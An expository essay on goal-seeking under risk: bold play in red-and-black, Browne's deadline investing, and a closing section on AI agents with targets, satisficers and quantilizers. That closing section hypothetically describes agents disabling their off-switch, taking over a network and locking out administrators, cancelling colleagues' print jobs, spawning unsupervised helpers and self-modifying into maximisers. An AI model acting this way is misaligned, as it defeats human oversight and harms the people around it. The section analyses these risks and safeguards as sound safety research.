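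With p = 0.45, timid play loses 5.3 of her 8 units on average, leaving 2.7 and a 2.7/16 = 0.167 chance of reaching the target. The single bold bet loses only 0.8 units on average, leaving 7.2 and a 7.2/16 = 0.45 chance. She should therefore reach the end of the game with as little total betting as possible when the odds are unfavourable.

### The formula for timid play

Let f(x) be the timid gambler's chance of success when she has x units. After one more bet she has x + 1 or x − 1, so

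f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1), with f(0) = 0 and f(a) = 1.

Writing the left side as p f(x) + q f(x) and rearranging gives

p [f(x + 1) − f(x)] = q [f(x) − f(x − 1)].

Each additional unit therefore raises her chance of success by q/p times as much as the unit before it. These increases form a geometric series, and adding them up gives

f(x) = ((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1).

For p = ½ all the increases are equal, so f(x) = x/a. When she starts halfway to her goal, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + (q/p)ˣ). With p = 0.45 and x = 8, this is 1/(1 + 4.98) = 0.167.

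The same gambler's chance of success depends heavily on the size of her stake. If she stakes a tenth of a unit each time, she in effect starts with 80 small units and needs 160, and her chance falls to about one in nine million.

### The equation for bold play

Under bold play, only the ratio of the gambler's fortune to her goal matters, so it is convenient to set the goal to 1. Let F(x) be her chance of success when she has a fraction x of it. With up to half the goal, she stakes everything, so a win doubles her fortune and a loss ends the game. With more than half, she stakes the missing 1 − x, so a win ends the game and a loss leaves her with 2x − 1. Therefore

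F(x) = p F(2x) for x ≤ ½,

F(x) = p + (1 − p) F(2x − 1) for x ≥ ½,

with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. For p = 0.45 this gives

- F(½) = 0.45
- F(¼) = 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025
- F(¾) = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.6975.

With the same fractions of a 16-unit goal, timid play succeeds with probability 0.052 from 4 units and 0.425 from 12.

The gambler with $1,000 who needs $10,000 would stake everything on each of her first three bets for as long as she kept winning: $1,000, then $2,000, then $4,000. If she wins all three, she has $8,000 and stakes only the $2,000 she still needs. If she loses that bet, she has $6,000 and stakes $4,000. When her probability of winning each bet is p = 0.45, this strategy gives her a 6.8% chance of reaching $10,000. Betting $100 at a time would give her about one chance in 80 million. Even at fair odds, no strategy could give her more than a 10% chance.

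The equation makes the left half of F's graph a copy of the whole, shrunk to a height of p, and the right half a copy shrunk to a height of 1 − p. Each copy contains smaller copies, and so on without end. In *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) give an exact formula for the best achievable probability and describe its graph as fractal, with a slope that is either zero or infinite. They studied the problem because it is an early example in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. A learner that approximates this graph with a smooth curve will miss its fine structure, however long it trains.

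### Why nothing does better

Dubins and Savage proved that when p is at most one half, no strategy has a higher chance of success than bold play. Siegrist gives a two-part proof.

The first part is a test for any strategy. Let V(x) be its chance of success from x. The strategy is optimal if, for every fortune x and every permitted stake y,

V(x) ≥ p V(x + y) + q V(x − y).

The right side is the gambler's chance of success if she stakes y once and then returns to the strategy. The test checks only single departures, but this is enough to show that no other strategy does better. If the inequality holds and she follows another strategy throughout, the average of V at her current fortune never rises from one bet to the next. This average starts at V(x). At the end, V is 1 if she has reached the goal and 0 if she is broke, so its final average is the other strategy's chance of success. That chance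 therefore cannot exceed V(x).

For example, suppose that p is 0.45 and that a gambler with half her goal stakes a quarter of the goal instead of all her money. She then has either ¾ of the goal, with a 0.6975 chance of reaching it, or ¼, with a 0.2025 chance. Her overall chance of success is 0.45 × 0.6975 + 0.55 × 0.2025 ≈ 0.425, which is less than the 0.45 she would have by staking everything.

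The second part shows that bold play passes the test for every fortune and every stake. Let u = x − y and v = x + y be the two fortunes that the bet can lead to, and let

D(u, v) = F((u + v)/2) − q F(u) − p F(v).

D is how much the gambler's chance of reaching the target falls when they depart from bold play, so we need to show that D is never negative. The equation for F lets us write D in terms of its value for a simpler pair of fortunes.

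- If u and v are both in the lower half, D(u, v) = p D(2u, 2v).
- If both are in the upper half, D(u, v) = q D(2u − 1, 2v − 1).
- If u is in the lower half and v in the upper half, let s be the smaller of 2u and 2v − 1, and let t be the larger. Then D(u, v) is q [D(s, t) + (q − p) F(s)] if x is at most ½, and p [D(s, t) + (q − p)(1 − F(t))] if x is at least ½.

If u and v have finitely many binary digits, as ¾ = 0.11 does, each doubling removes one digit. Repeating the step eventually leads to a pair in which both fortunes are 0 or 1, where D is 0. None of the terms added along the way is negative, because q is at least p, so D cannot be negative for the original pair. The result extends to all other fortunes because F is continuous. The proof fails at favourable odds because q − p is then negative, so the added terms can be negative too.

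### Other strategies that do as well

Bold play is not the only best strategy. Suppose the gambler has 10 units, wants 16 and wins with probability 0.45. Under bold play she stakes 6. She could instead stake 2, which leaves her with 12 or 8, and then play boldly. Her chance of success is 0.561 either way, so the average total staked is also the same, at 10.2 units.

Staking 2 is the first step of what Siegrist calls the second-order bold strategy. With more than half the goal, the gambler plays boldly to reach the goal before her fortune falls to half. With less than half, she plays boldly to reach half. With exactly half, she stakes everything. Applying the same idea within each half gives a third-order strategy, and continuing this way gives infinitely many optimal strategies. In another paper called *How to Gamble If You Must*, Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp call the solution "highly non-unique"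 and consider it somewhat misleading to say only that bold play is optimal.

The same paper describes a casino, suggested by Yehuda Vardi, where the gambler chooses the odds as well as the stake and loses the same share of each stake on average whatever odds she picks. She does best by repeatedly staking a tiny amount, at odds long enough for a single win to take her to the goal, until she has almost nothing left. If she loses 10% of each stake on average, as with even-money bets at p = 0.45, and starts with half her goal, she can get as close as she likes to a success probability of 1 − 0.5⁰·⁹ = 0.464. No strategy reaches this limit, because a smaller stake at longer odds always does slightly better. Betting everything at once is therefore partly a consequence of even-money odds.

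### House limits

Casinos usually limit the size of a bet. The natural version of bold play is then to stake the limit, unless the gambler has less than that or needs less to reach the goal. According to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004), Wilkins proved in 1972 that this strategy is still optimal if the limit is a third of the goal, a quarter, a fifth and so on. But *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) showed that it is not always optimal for limits between these fractions.

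Schweinsberg's explanation is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the goal is 100, the betting limit is 30 and the gambler has 49.

| First stake | Fortune after losing it | Fortune after each later win |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (bold) | 19 | 38, 68, 98, 100 |
| 29 | 20 | 40, 70, 100 |

If she wins the first bet, one more win takes her to 100 in both cases. If she loses it, the slightly smaller stake leaves her needing three more wins instead of four. When the chance of winning each bet is very small, needing one fewer win after a loss matters more than any other difference between the two stakes, so she should stake 29.

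Heath and colleagues' result covers only games in which that chance is small enough. Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the goal, bold play is not optimal from some starting fortune for every p below one half. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2008), in *On Nonoptimality of Bold Play for Subfair Red-and-Black*, conjecture the same for all rational limits except those Wilkins covered, and prove it for some, such as three eighths of the goal. These theorems show that a better strategy exists, but not that it is much better. Schweinsberg's proof uses stakes only slightly below the bold ones.

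### Whole units and inflation

Requiring bets in whole units does not by itself make bold play worse than another strategy. If the gambler's fortune and goal are whole numbers, every bold stake is too, so the restriction only removes some of the alternatives. But according to Schweinsberg, Dubins found in 1998 that bold play may not be the best strategy in this setting if the chance of winning depends on the gambler's fortune, even if it is always below one half. Suppose the goal is 16 and the chance of winning is 10% when she has exactly 8 units and 45% otherwise. From 4 units, bold play takes her to 8 and succeeds with probability 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. If she stakes 3 instead, she can reach 16 by way of 7 and 14, with probability 0.45³ ≈ 0.091.

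Inflation raises the gambler's target as she plays. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos* (Chen, Shepp and colleagues, 2005) considers a man who will be killed at dawn unless he repays a loan shark in full, and whose debt grows by a fraction α every time he bets. With even-money bets at unfavourable odds, bold play remains optimal. If a win pays r times the stake, however, bold play is no longer optimal when r is above 1 and α is at least 1/r but below r, even though a growing debt seems to be a reason to finish quickly. The debt would have to grow by at least 50% per bet at odds of 2 to 1, but only by about 3% at 35 to 1, the payout on a single number in roulette.

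### Favourable odds

When p is above one half, the gambler gains on average from every unit she stakes, so she wants to bet as much as possible in total before the game ends. If there is a minimum bet, staking the minimum every time is optimal. Without a minimum, smaller stakes are better still. At p = 0.55, a gambler with 8 units and a goal of 16 succeeds with probability 0.833 if she stakes one unit at a time, 0.961 with half units and 0.998 with quarter units. If money were perfectly divisible, she could reach her goal with probability 1 by always staking 10% of her current fortune, or whatever she still needs if that is less, because she would never go broke and her gains would eventually outweigh her losses.

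Small stakes have the disadvantage of taking a long time. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) compares strategies for turning $100 into $200 when the probability of winning each bet is 0.6 and stakes are whole dollars.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 each time | almost 100% | 500 |
| About 10% of the current fortune | 99.988% | 45 |
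| Bold play | 60% | 1 |

If a gambler stakes about a tenth of her fortune instead of $1, she shortens the game by a factor of eleven and adds only about one in 8,000 to her risk of failure. If she wants only to maximise her chance of success, she would still stake $1, because she gives no weight to time.

### When a target makes an agent seek risk

Red-and-black illustrates a more general pattern in which an agent with a target tends to seek variance when it expects to fall short of the target and to avoid variance when it expects to exceed it. The pattern holds exactly for normally distributed returns with mean μ and standard deviation σ, because the chance of reaching a target τ then rises with (μ − τ)/σ, as in Roy's safety-first rule. A larger σ moves this ratio towards 0, which raises the chance of success when μ is below τ and lowers it when μ is above τ.

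| Expected return | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 below the target | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 2 above the target | 97.7% | 69.1% |

Whether an agent should bet boldly depends on whether its fortune tends to grow or shrink, rather than on how close it is to the target. At p = 0.55, a gambler with only 1 of the 16 units she needs should still play timidly. She succeeds with probability 0.189 by staking one unit at a time and 0.092 by playing boldly, because favourable odds will carry her to the goal if she survives long enough. At p = 0.45, a gambler with 12 of the 16 units should stake the 4 she still needs, because her fortune will tend to shrink if she keeps betting. Her probability of success is 0.698 if she plays boldly and 0.425 if she stakes one unit at a time.

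A deadline can change the agent's best strategy. If the gambler with 1 unit and favourable odds may bet only four times, she can reach 16 only by doubling her money four times in a row, so she has to stake everything on every bet.

For returns that are not normal, variance is only a rough guide to the chance of success. If an agent needs to gain 1, a gamble that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability succeeds half the time. A gamble that gives +3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 otherwise has the same mean (0) and variance (1), but succeeds only 10% of the time. Extra variance can also hurt an agent whose expected result is below the target. If the gambler with 12 of 16 units staked all 12, she would end with 24 or nothing, and her chance of success would drop from 0.698 to 0.45. Bold play avoids this because she stakes no more than she needs to reach the goal with one win.

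A target can make a gambler bolder or more cautious than someone who maximises expected money. At p = 0.45, someone maximising expected money does not bet at all, because every bet loses money on average. The gambler who has 8 units and needs 16 stakes all 8, which loses her 0.8 units on average but gives her a 45% chance of reaching her goal. At p = 0.55, someone maximising expected money over a fixed number of bets stakes everything each time, even though a single loss leaves them with nothing. A gambler with a goal and no deadline instead makes the smallest bets the casino allows.

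## Reaching a wealth goal by a deadline

A gambler with favourable odds and no deadline does best with tiny bets, because she can wait for her advantage to add up. With a deadline, the best strategy again ends with her either reaching the target or losing everything.

Suppose a gambler has 8 units, needs 16, wins each even-money bet with probability 0.6 and may bet only three times. There are eight possible sequences of wins and losses. A win adds as much as a loss would take away, so whatever strategy she uses, her final fortunes across the eight sequences add up to 8 × 8 = 64. At most four sequences can therefore leave her with 16 units, and if four do, the other four must leave her with nothing.

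She should pick the four most likely sequences, which are three wins (0.216) and the three ways of winning exactly twice (0.144 each). Her chance of success is then 0.648. To carry out this plan, she stakes 4 units on each of the first two bets and, if she then has 8 units, stakes them all on the third. Bold play would give her a 0.6 chance, and betting one unit at a time could not get her to 16.

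### Browne's problem

Sid Browne solved the continuous version of this problem in 1999, and Krabichler and Wunsch restate and extend his solution in *Hedging goals* (2023). An investor has wealth x and wants to hold a sum H at date T. She can move money at any time, without fees, between a bond that pays interest r and a stock with expected return μ and volatility σ. Changes in the logarithm of the stock price are normally distributed. She may borrow to buy more stock, but her wealth may never fall below zero.

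The discounted goal, He^(−rT), is the amount that would grow to H in bonds. If she already has that much, she buys bonds and is certain to succeed. Otherwise, let z be her wealth divided by the discounted goal, and let θ = (μ − r)/σ be the stock's expected return above interest per unit of volatility. The highest achievable probability of success is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + θ√T),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ.

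The proof uses the same reasoning as the three bets. Let P\* be the probabilities that would apply if the stock earned only the interest rate on average. Under P\*, no trading strategy gains or loses on average relative to bonds, so the investor can secure the goal in a set of outcomes A only if P\*(A) is at most z. She wants the set with the highest real probability, so she picks the outcomes whose real probability is highest relative to their probability under P\*. If θ is positive, these are the outcomes in which the stock ends highest.

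She therefore aims to hold H if the stock ends at or above some level K, and nothing otherwise. A contract with this payoff is called a digital option, and she sets its strike price K so that P\*(A) = z. In standard units, the logarithm of the final stock price has mean 0 under P\* and must exceed −Φ⁻¹(z) for her to reach H. Its real mean is θ√T, which gives the formula.

Suppose the investor has half the discounted goal and θ is 0.4. Her chance of success is Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.655 with one year left and Φ(1.265) ≈ 0.897 with ten years left. If she fails, she loses everything, which has a probability of about 34.5% with one year left and 10.3% with ten.

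She may take this risk to close a very small gap. If she has 99% of the discounted goal and one year left, investing only in bonds would certainly leave her 1% short. The optimal strategy reaches the goal with probability 99.7% and otherwise leaves her with nothing.

### How much capital a given probability needs

The formula can also give the wealth needed for a chosen probability of success α:

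z = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − θ√T).

With ten years and θ = 0.4, the investor needs 51% of the discounted goal for a 90% chance, 65% for a 95% chance and 86% for a 99% chance.

In *Quantile hedging*, Föllmer and Leukert (1999) study this problem for a goal that may depend on the stock price, such as the amount a bank must pay the holder of an option it has sold. They find the best set of outcomes with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test with a given rate of false alarms. They credit the method to a 1995 paper by Kulldorff on reaching a level by a given time.

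In Föllmer and Leukert's example, a bank has sold a ten-year call option, which pays the amount by which the stock ends above a fixed price. If the bank accepts a 1% chance of falling short, it needs only 75% of the capital that a perfect hedge requires. It needs 49% for a 5% chance and 33% for a 10% chance. These savings are large partly because the stock's volatility is 100% a year. The bank saves the money by leaving itself unprotected when the stock has risen furthest, which is when it owes the most. Föllmer and Leukert note that the criterion can be criticised for ignoring the size of the shortfall.

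### The holding near the deadline

To replicate the digital option, the investor keeps the following share of her wealth in the stock:

φ(Φ⁻¹(z)) / (zσ√(T − t)),

where φ is the standard normal density, T − t is the time left and z is her current wealth divided by the current discounted goal. The table shows this share for a volatility of 20%. Above 100%, she is borrowing.

| Time left | 10% of the discounted goal | 50% | 90% |
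|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 277% | 126% | 31% |
| 1 year | 877% | 399% | 97% |
| 1 month | 3,040% | 1,382% | 338% |
| 1 week | 6,328% | 2,877% | 703% |

The share rises as the deadline approaches and after losses. An investor with half the discounted goal and a week left holds stock worth 29 times her wealth, so a sudden fall of 3.5% would wipe her out. As the time left shrinks to zero, her chance of success approaches z. She is then in effect making a fair bet, and the stock's higher expected return no longer helps her.

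In most runs, though, it is clear a week before the deadline which side of K the stock will finish on. The investor then has either almost nothing left to invest or almost the whole goal, in which case she holds mostly bonds. At 99.9% of the discounted goal, for instance, her stock share is only 12%. Her stock holding becomes extreme when the stock is still close to K.

The stock's expected return does not appear in the formula for the holding, so an investor who overestimates it follows the same strategy but overestimates her chance of reaching the goal. If she believes θ is 0.4 but it is 0.2, her ten-year chance is 74%, not the 90% she expects.

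### Comparison with the growth-optimal policy

The growth-optimal policy always keeps a share θ/σ of wealth in the stock, which is 200% in this example. It is a poor way to reach a wealth goal by a deadline, even though it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth at any date and, according to Browne's *Risk-Constrained Dynamic Active Portfolio Management*, minimises the expected time to reach any higher level of wealth.

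| Policy, starting from half the discounted goal | Success in 1 year | Success in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-optimal throughout | 6% | 53% |
| Growth-optimal until bonds can secure the goal | 12% | 77% |
| Browne's policy | 66% | 90% |

The growth-optimal investor never loses everything in this model, but after ten years she has a 5% chance of having less than 28% of her starting wealth, adjusted for interest.

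Browne calls it disturbing that the growth-optimal policy is the same whatever benchmark the investor wants to beat. Under this policy, the investor's chance of reaching one level relative to the benchmark before falling to another does not depend on the benchmark or the assets. For example, her chance of doubling her wealth relative to bonds before it halves is always two in three. Browne instead proposes minimising the expected time to the goal while limiting the probability of falling to a set lower level. The resulting policy depends on her current wealth.

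### Putting a floor under wealth

Krabichler and Wunsch consider the all-or-nothing strategy too risky for most uses, and argue that retirement savings in particular should not depend on a single yes-or-no outcome. One remedy, which they adapt from Browne, is a floor. The investor puts the amount she cannot afford to lose in bonds and uses the rest to replicate a digital option that pays the difference between the floor and the goal. If the floor is a fraction f of the discounted goal, her chance of success is

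Φ(Φ⁻¹((z − f)/(1 − f)) + θ√T).

The table continues the example with z = 0.5 and θ = 0.4.

| Starting wealth protected | Success in 1 year | Success in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 48.8% | 79.8% |
| 80% | 28.5% | 61.7% |
| 90% | 17.5% | 47.2% |

With ten years to go, protecting half her wealth lowers her chance of success by about ten percentage points. She still gambles with everything above the floor, so she ends with either the goal or the floor.

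### Penalising the shortfall

Another remedy is to minimise the average of (H − V)ᵖ, counting runs that reach the goal as zero, where H is the goal, V is final wealth and p sets how heavily large shortfalls count. In *Efficient Hedging*, Föllmer and Leukert show that maximising the probability of success is the limiting case as p approaches 0.

Krabichler and Wunsch prove that setting p to 1, which penalises the average shortfall, gives exactly the same optimal policy as Browne's when the goal is fixed. With this penalty, each euro up to the goal is equally valuable, so the investor buys euros in the outcomes where they are cheapest relative to their probability, until she has the full goal there. The result is again a digital option. The same penalty made the agent cautious in the two-step example, but the risky action there lost money on average, whereas here the stock earns more than the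 bond on average.

The policy changes when p is above 1, because each additional euro of shortfall then adds a larger penalty than the one before. In Krabichler and Wunsch's example, an investor starts with 70 and wants to reach 100 in ten years. The interest rate is 1%, and stocks have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 30%. With bonds alone, the 70 would grow to 77.4.

| Penalty | Mean final wealth | Level exceeded in 95% of runs | Chance of reaching 100 |
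|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 93.2 | 0 | 93% |
| p = 1.5 | 88.5 | 49.6 | 0% |
| p = 5 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are exact. When p is above 1, a tiny shortfall carries almost no penalty, so the investor always leaves one and uses the money to reduce larger shortfalls. She may come very close to 100 but never reaches it. As p grows, she moves towards holding only bonds.

*Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (Liang, Strub and colleagues, 2026) models an investor who gets partial credit for the share of the goal funded by the deadline and a higher reward for reaching the goal sooner. Some extreme behaviour remains. The best stock holding can rise when the stock's expected return falls, because an investor who moves to bonds may never reach her goal. More impatient investors take more risk, which makes them more likely both to reach the goal early and to fall far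 short of it.

### Trading once a week

Browne's result assumes the investor can adjust her holding continuously and at no cost. Krabichler and Wunsch simulated the example with p = 1 for an investor who trades once a week. They also trained a neural network to choose the holdings, using a smoothed version of the shortfall penalty.

| Strategy | Trading cost | Reached 100 | Level exceeded in 95% of runs | Mean |
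|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browne's, continuous | none | 93% | 0 | 93.2 |
| Browne's, weekly | none | 47% | 4.1 | 93.2 |
| Browne's, weekly | 0.5% | 1% | −3.0 | 88.4 |
| Neural network, weekly | none | 41% | 48.7 | 91.1 |
| Neural network, weekly | 0.5% | 36% | 49.0 | 89.1 |

The fall from 93% to 47% is less serious than it looks, because the mean hardly changes and many of the additional failures must therefore be near misses. Aiming for 102 instead of 100 would probably turn many of them into successes, and in the continuous model it would lower the chance of reaching 100 by less than one percentage point. With trading costs, the network reaches 100 far more often than Browne's strategy, but both score 0.88 on a measure that gives partial credit for the share of the goal reached.

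The negative number in the table is a more serious problem. An investor who trades continuously can reduce her holding as the price falls, so she never owes more than she has. If she trades weekly, the stock can fall too far before she can react. A sudden crash would have the same effect even if she watched the market constantly.

### Borrowing and ruin

Browne's strategy can also require almost unlimited borrowing. Suppose instead that the investor cannot borrow and holds only stock until she can secure the goal with bonds. If she starts with half the discounted goal, θ = 0.4 and volatility is 20%, she succeeds about 60% of the time with a ten-year deadline, but only about once in 700 attempts with a one-year deadline. A borrowing limit prevents most last-minute gambling because an unleveraged stock holding almost never doubles in a few weeks.

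Time is much more valuable when position sizes are limited. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (Campbell, Capponi and Parashar, 2026) applies such limits to households that save for retirement and for an emergency at an unknown date. A household that starts at age 25 with $100,000 scores about 0.85 on a weighted average of its chances of meeting the two goals. One that starts at 50 needs about $1.07 million for the same score.

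Requiring that wealth never fall below zero lowers the investor's chance of success, as a limit on borrowing does. If lenders let her end up owing as much as the discounted goal, her one-year chance would rise from 66% to 86%. If they let her owe ten times that amount, it would be 98%, and with no limit on her debts she could bring it as close to 100% as she liked.

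## Does a target limit an AI agent's ambition?

An investor who holds enough bonds to cover her goal stops gambling, because more money cannot raise her chance of success. Some people hope that a target would restrain an AI agent in the same way. An agent that maximises the number of paperclips it makes has a reason to add any mine or factory that could help it produce more. If it only has to make ten, an eleventh is worth nothing to it, so it seems to have no use for extra mines or factories.

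But the investor stops because the bonds in Browne's model never default. If they could default, she could still improve her chances by buying spare bonds, insuring them or monitoring the issuer. An agent with a target has the same reason to check and protect what it has achieved.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that turns more and more of the universe into paperclips, and a programmer who hopes to prevent this by asking for a million paperclips and no more. Bostrom argues that the AI would still have no reason to stop at a million, because a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed" and so can always raise its expected utility by counting again. He allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation or if its goal also penalises far-reaching effects on the world.

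### When extra certainty is worth something

Suppose an agent has a harmless plan for making ten working paperclips, and it estimates that the plan will succeed with probability p.

If the harmless plan's probability of success, p, is exactly 1, any other plan, such as seizing a factory, can at best tie with it, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. This probability is the agent's own estimate. An agent that treats its counter as infallible is certain of success once the counter shows the target of ten, even if the counter is broken.

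Most of the agents in earlier sections can reach this kind of certainty, because they observe every reward exactly. If no reward is negative, an agent whose remaining target has fallen to 0 will succeed whatever it does next. Bostrom's endless recounting cannot arise in such a model, because it requires an agent that can doubt its observations or a success that later events can undo.

If p is below 1, the agent prefers any plan with a higher probability of success, however small the difference. Suppose that 1% of paperclips are defective and the agent can't test them.

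| Paperclips made | Chance that at least ten work |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 11 | 99.5% |
| 12 | 99.98% |
| 13 | 99.9993% |

A target of at least ten paperclips does not even limit how many paperclips an agent makes. If materials are free, an agent that maximises its chance of reaching the target will always make another.

Recounting has the same effect if the agent can correct any mistake it finds. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent has miscounted and is short of its target, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The first recount adds 0.0009 to its chance of success, and the tenth adds less than a trillionth. All recounts together add only 0.001, but if recounting has no downside, the agent always prefers to recount once more.

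The agent behaves this way mainly because it ranks plans only by their probability of reaching the target, so it prefers a plan that raises this probability by a trillionth, whatever effort or damage the plan involves. An agent that considers effort and damage only to break ties between equally probable plans has the same preference. Doubt alone does not produce this behaviour, since Simon's house seller may also doubt that his buyer will pay but does not keep checking forever.

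The argument also assumes that drastic plans make success more likely, but they may not. In a reply to Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), one reader points out that an agent might not try to take over the world, because the attempt would arouse opposition and could lead to the agent's defeat. If making twelve paperclips succeeds 99.98% of the time and seizing the factory succeeds 99% of the time, even an agent that cares only about its chance of success leaves the factory alone. A more capable agent might succeed at seizing the factory often enough to prefer that plan. Whether the target restrains an agent can therefore depend on how capable the agent is.

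### Costs, deadlines and stopping rules

A small penalty for each recount is enough to make the agent stop recounting. If the penalty equals the loss of a one-in-a-million chance of success, the agent stops after three recounts, because a fourth would add only 0.0000009 to its chance of success.

The same penalty does little to discourage the agent from guarding against larger risks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the agent off before it finishes. Disabling the switch could raise its chance of success by up to five percentage points, enough to offset the penalty for 50,000 recounts. To prevent this, the designer has to attach a much larger penalty to disabling the switch, which requires either thinking of the switch in advance or finding a reliable general measure of side effects.

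A deadline limits the period in which extra effort can help. If success depends only on how many paperclips are in a box at 5 pm, nothing the agent does afterwards affects its score. But the agent is then indifferent to what happens after 5 pm and has no reason to stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that short time horizons and goals that need few resources should make building infrastructure less worthwhile than working on the task directly. However, a deadline can also push an agent that is behind towards a drastic plan, because only such a plan may still work in time, as in bold play.

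The designer could instead program the agent to halt when its count reaches ten. This stops the agent, but not necessarily anything it has built. Another reader of Armstrong's post argues that a simple way to reach a goal is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as possible. The helper may continue unsupervised after the agent has stopped.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

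Armstrong's post concerns an agent that accepts any plan with at least a set level of expected utility. If utility equals the number of paperclips and the level is 9, the agent meets it once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. Unlike Bostrom's AI, it does not need to recount its paperclips. Armstrong distinguishes this agent from one with a bounded utility function, such as the step utility of a fixed target, and regards the latter as a kind of maximiser.

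He nevertheless argues that a satisficer that can modify itself is likely to be as dangerous as a maximiser.

1. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, because a satisficer sometimes accepts a worse option.
2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its level, it could also reach the level by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self.
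3. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the level.

Armstrong notes that the first step may not hold if other agents punish maximisers. The main gap is that the argument shows only that a satisficer would find the change acceptable, but the title says that satisficers "want" it. A satisficer whose existing plan already reaches the level has no reason under its rule to change. The third step also assumes a preference for easy plans, which isn't part of the definition of a satisficer.

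Armstrong answered a similar objection by saying that an agent might not reach its level if it remains a satisficer. A reader called BruceyB gave an example. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, and she takes part in a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. She would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and could expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her level only by becoming a maximiser.

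Sally runs into difficulty because she applies her original level again after the toss, like the driver who gives herself a new 60 minutes at every junction. If she plans ahead, she knows that she needs 10 paperclips after a win to make up for the 8 she would get after a loss, so she can refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. The example also sets her level at the highest expected value available, so any agent that reaches it must act as a maximiser would. With a level of 8.5, she could accept the 9.

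An agent that aims only to reach a set level of expected utility can also accept extreme gambles. Another reader observes that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which is enough for an agent with a target of 9. If the agent instead counts at most 9 paperclips in each outcome before taking the average, the gamble is worth almost nothing and the agent rejects it.

### Four agents and four plans

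The risks depend on how an agent uses its target. Suppose an office assistant program must deliver a printed report by 5 pm and has four plans. The last column gives the share of people who would choose each plan.

| Plan | Chance of success | Effort | Side effects | People who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the nearest printer | 90% | 1 | none | 50% |
| Use two printers and check both copies | 99.5% | 3 | some wasted paper | 45% |
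| Cancel everyone else's print jobs | 99.2% | 2 | colleagues miss their deadlines | 4.99% |
| Take over the network and lock out its administrators | 99.9% | 40 | severe | 0.01% |

Four agents with the same task would choose differently, even though none of them accounts for side effects. If an agent has a required success probability, it is 99%.

| Agent | Choice |
|---|---|
| Maximises the chance of success | Takes over the network |
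| Requires 99% and minimises effort | Cancels other people's jobs |
| Accepts any plan with at least 99% | Any plan except the nearest printer |
| Draws at random from the best 10% of what people do | Two printers (99.9%) or takes over the network (0.1%) |

The agent that maximises its chance of success accepts 37 extra units of effort and a disabled network to raise that chance by 0.4 percentage points over using two printers.

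The agent that minimises effort gains nothing from that improvement. Like the agent that stopped at seven units of effort, it does no more than is required. But it still minimises effort as hard as it can, so it cancels its colleagues' jobs to save one unit. It would also prefer to delegate the task to a more dangerous program if it counted only its own effort.

The agent that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of reaching the target doesn't optimise anything once it has found one. Its rule doesn't determine which of the other three plans it chooses. If it chooses at random, it takes over the network a third of the time. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, as Simon's house seller does, the result depends on its search order. A good search order could make the agent harmless, but the target doesn't determine that order.

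Both agents with a requirement become more dangerous if that requirement is too strict. With a requirement of 99.8%, taking over the network is the only acceptable plan, so both would choose it. At 90%, the agent that minimises effort would use the nearest printer and harm nobody.

### Quantilizers

The last agent in the table is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as what people would do in its position. It ranks the actions by expected utility, which here is the chance of success, keeps the best share q of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that share.

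The choice of q determines how far the quantilizer departs from ordinary behaviour.

| Share kept, q | Network takeover | Two printers | Cancelling jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 90% | 9.98% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If a person chooses an action with probability γ(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most γ(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

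expected harm ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm from imitating people. If a network takeover costs €1 million, takeovers cost €100 per task on average when people do the work and €1,000 when a 10% quantilizer does it. The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

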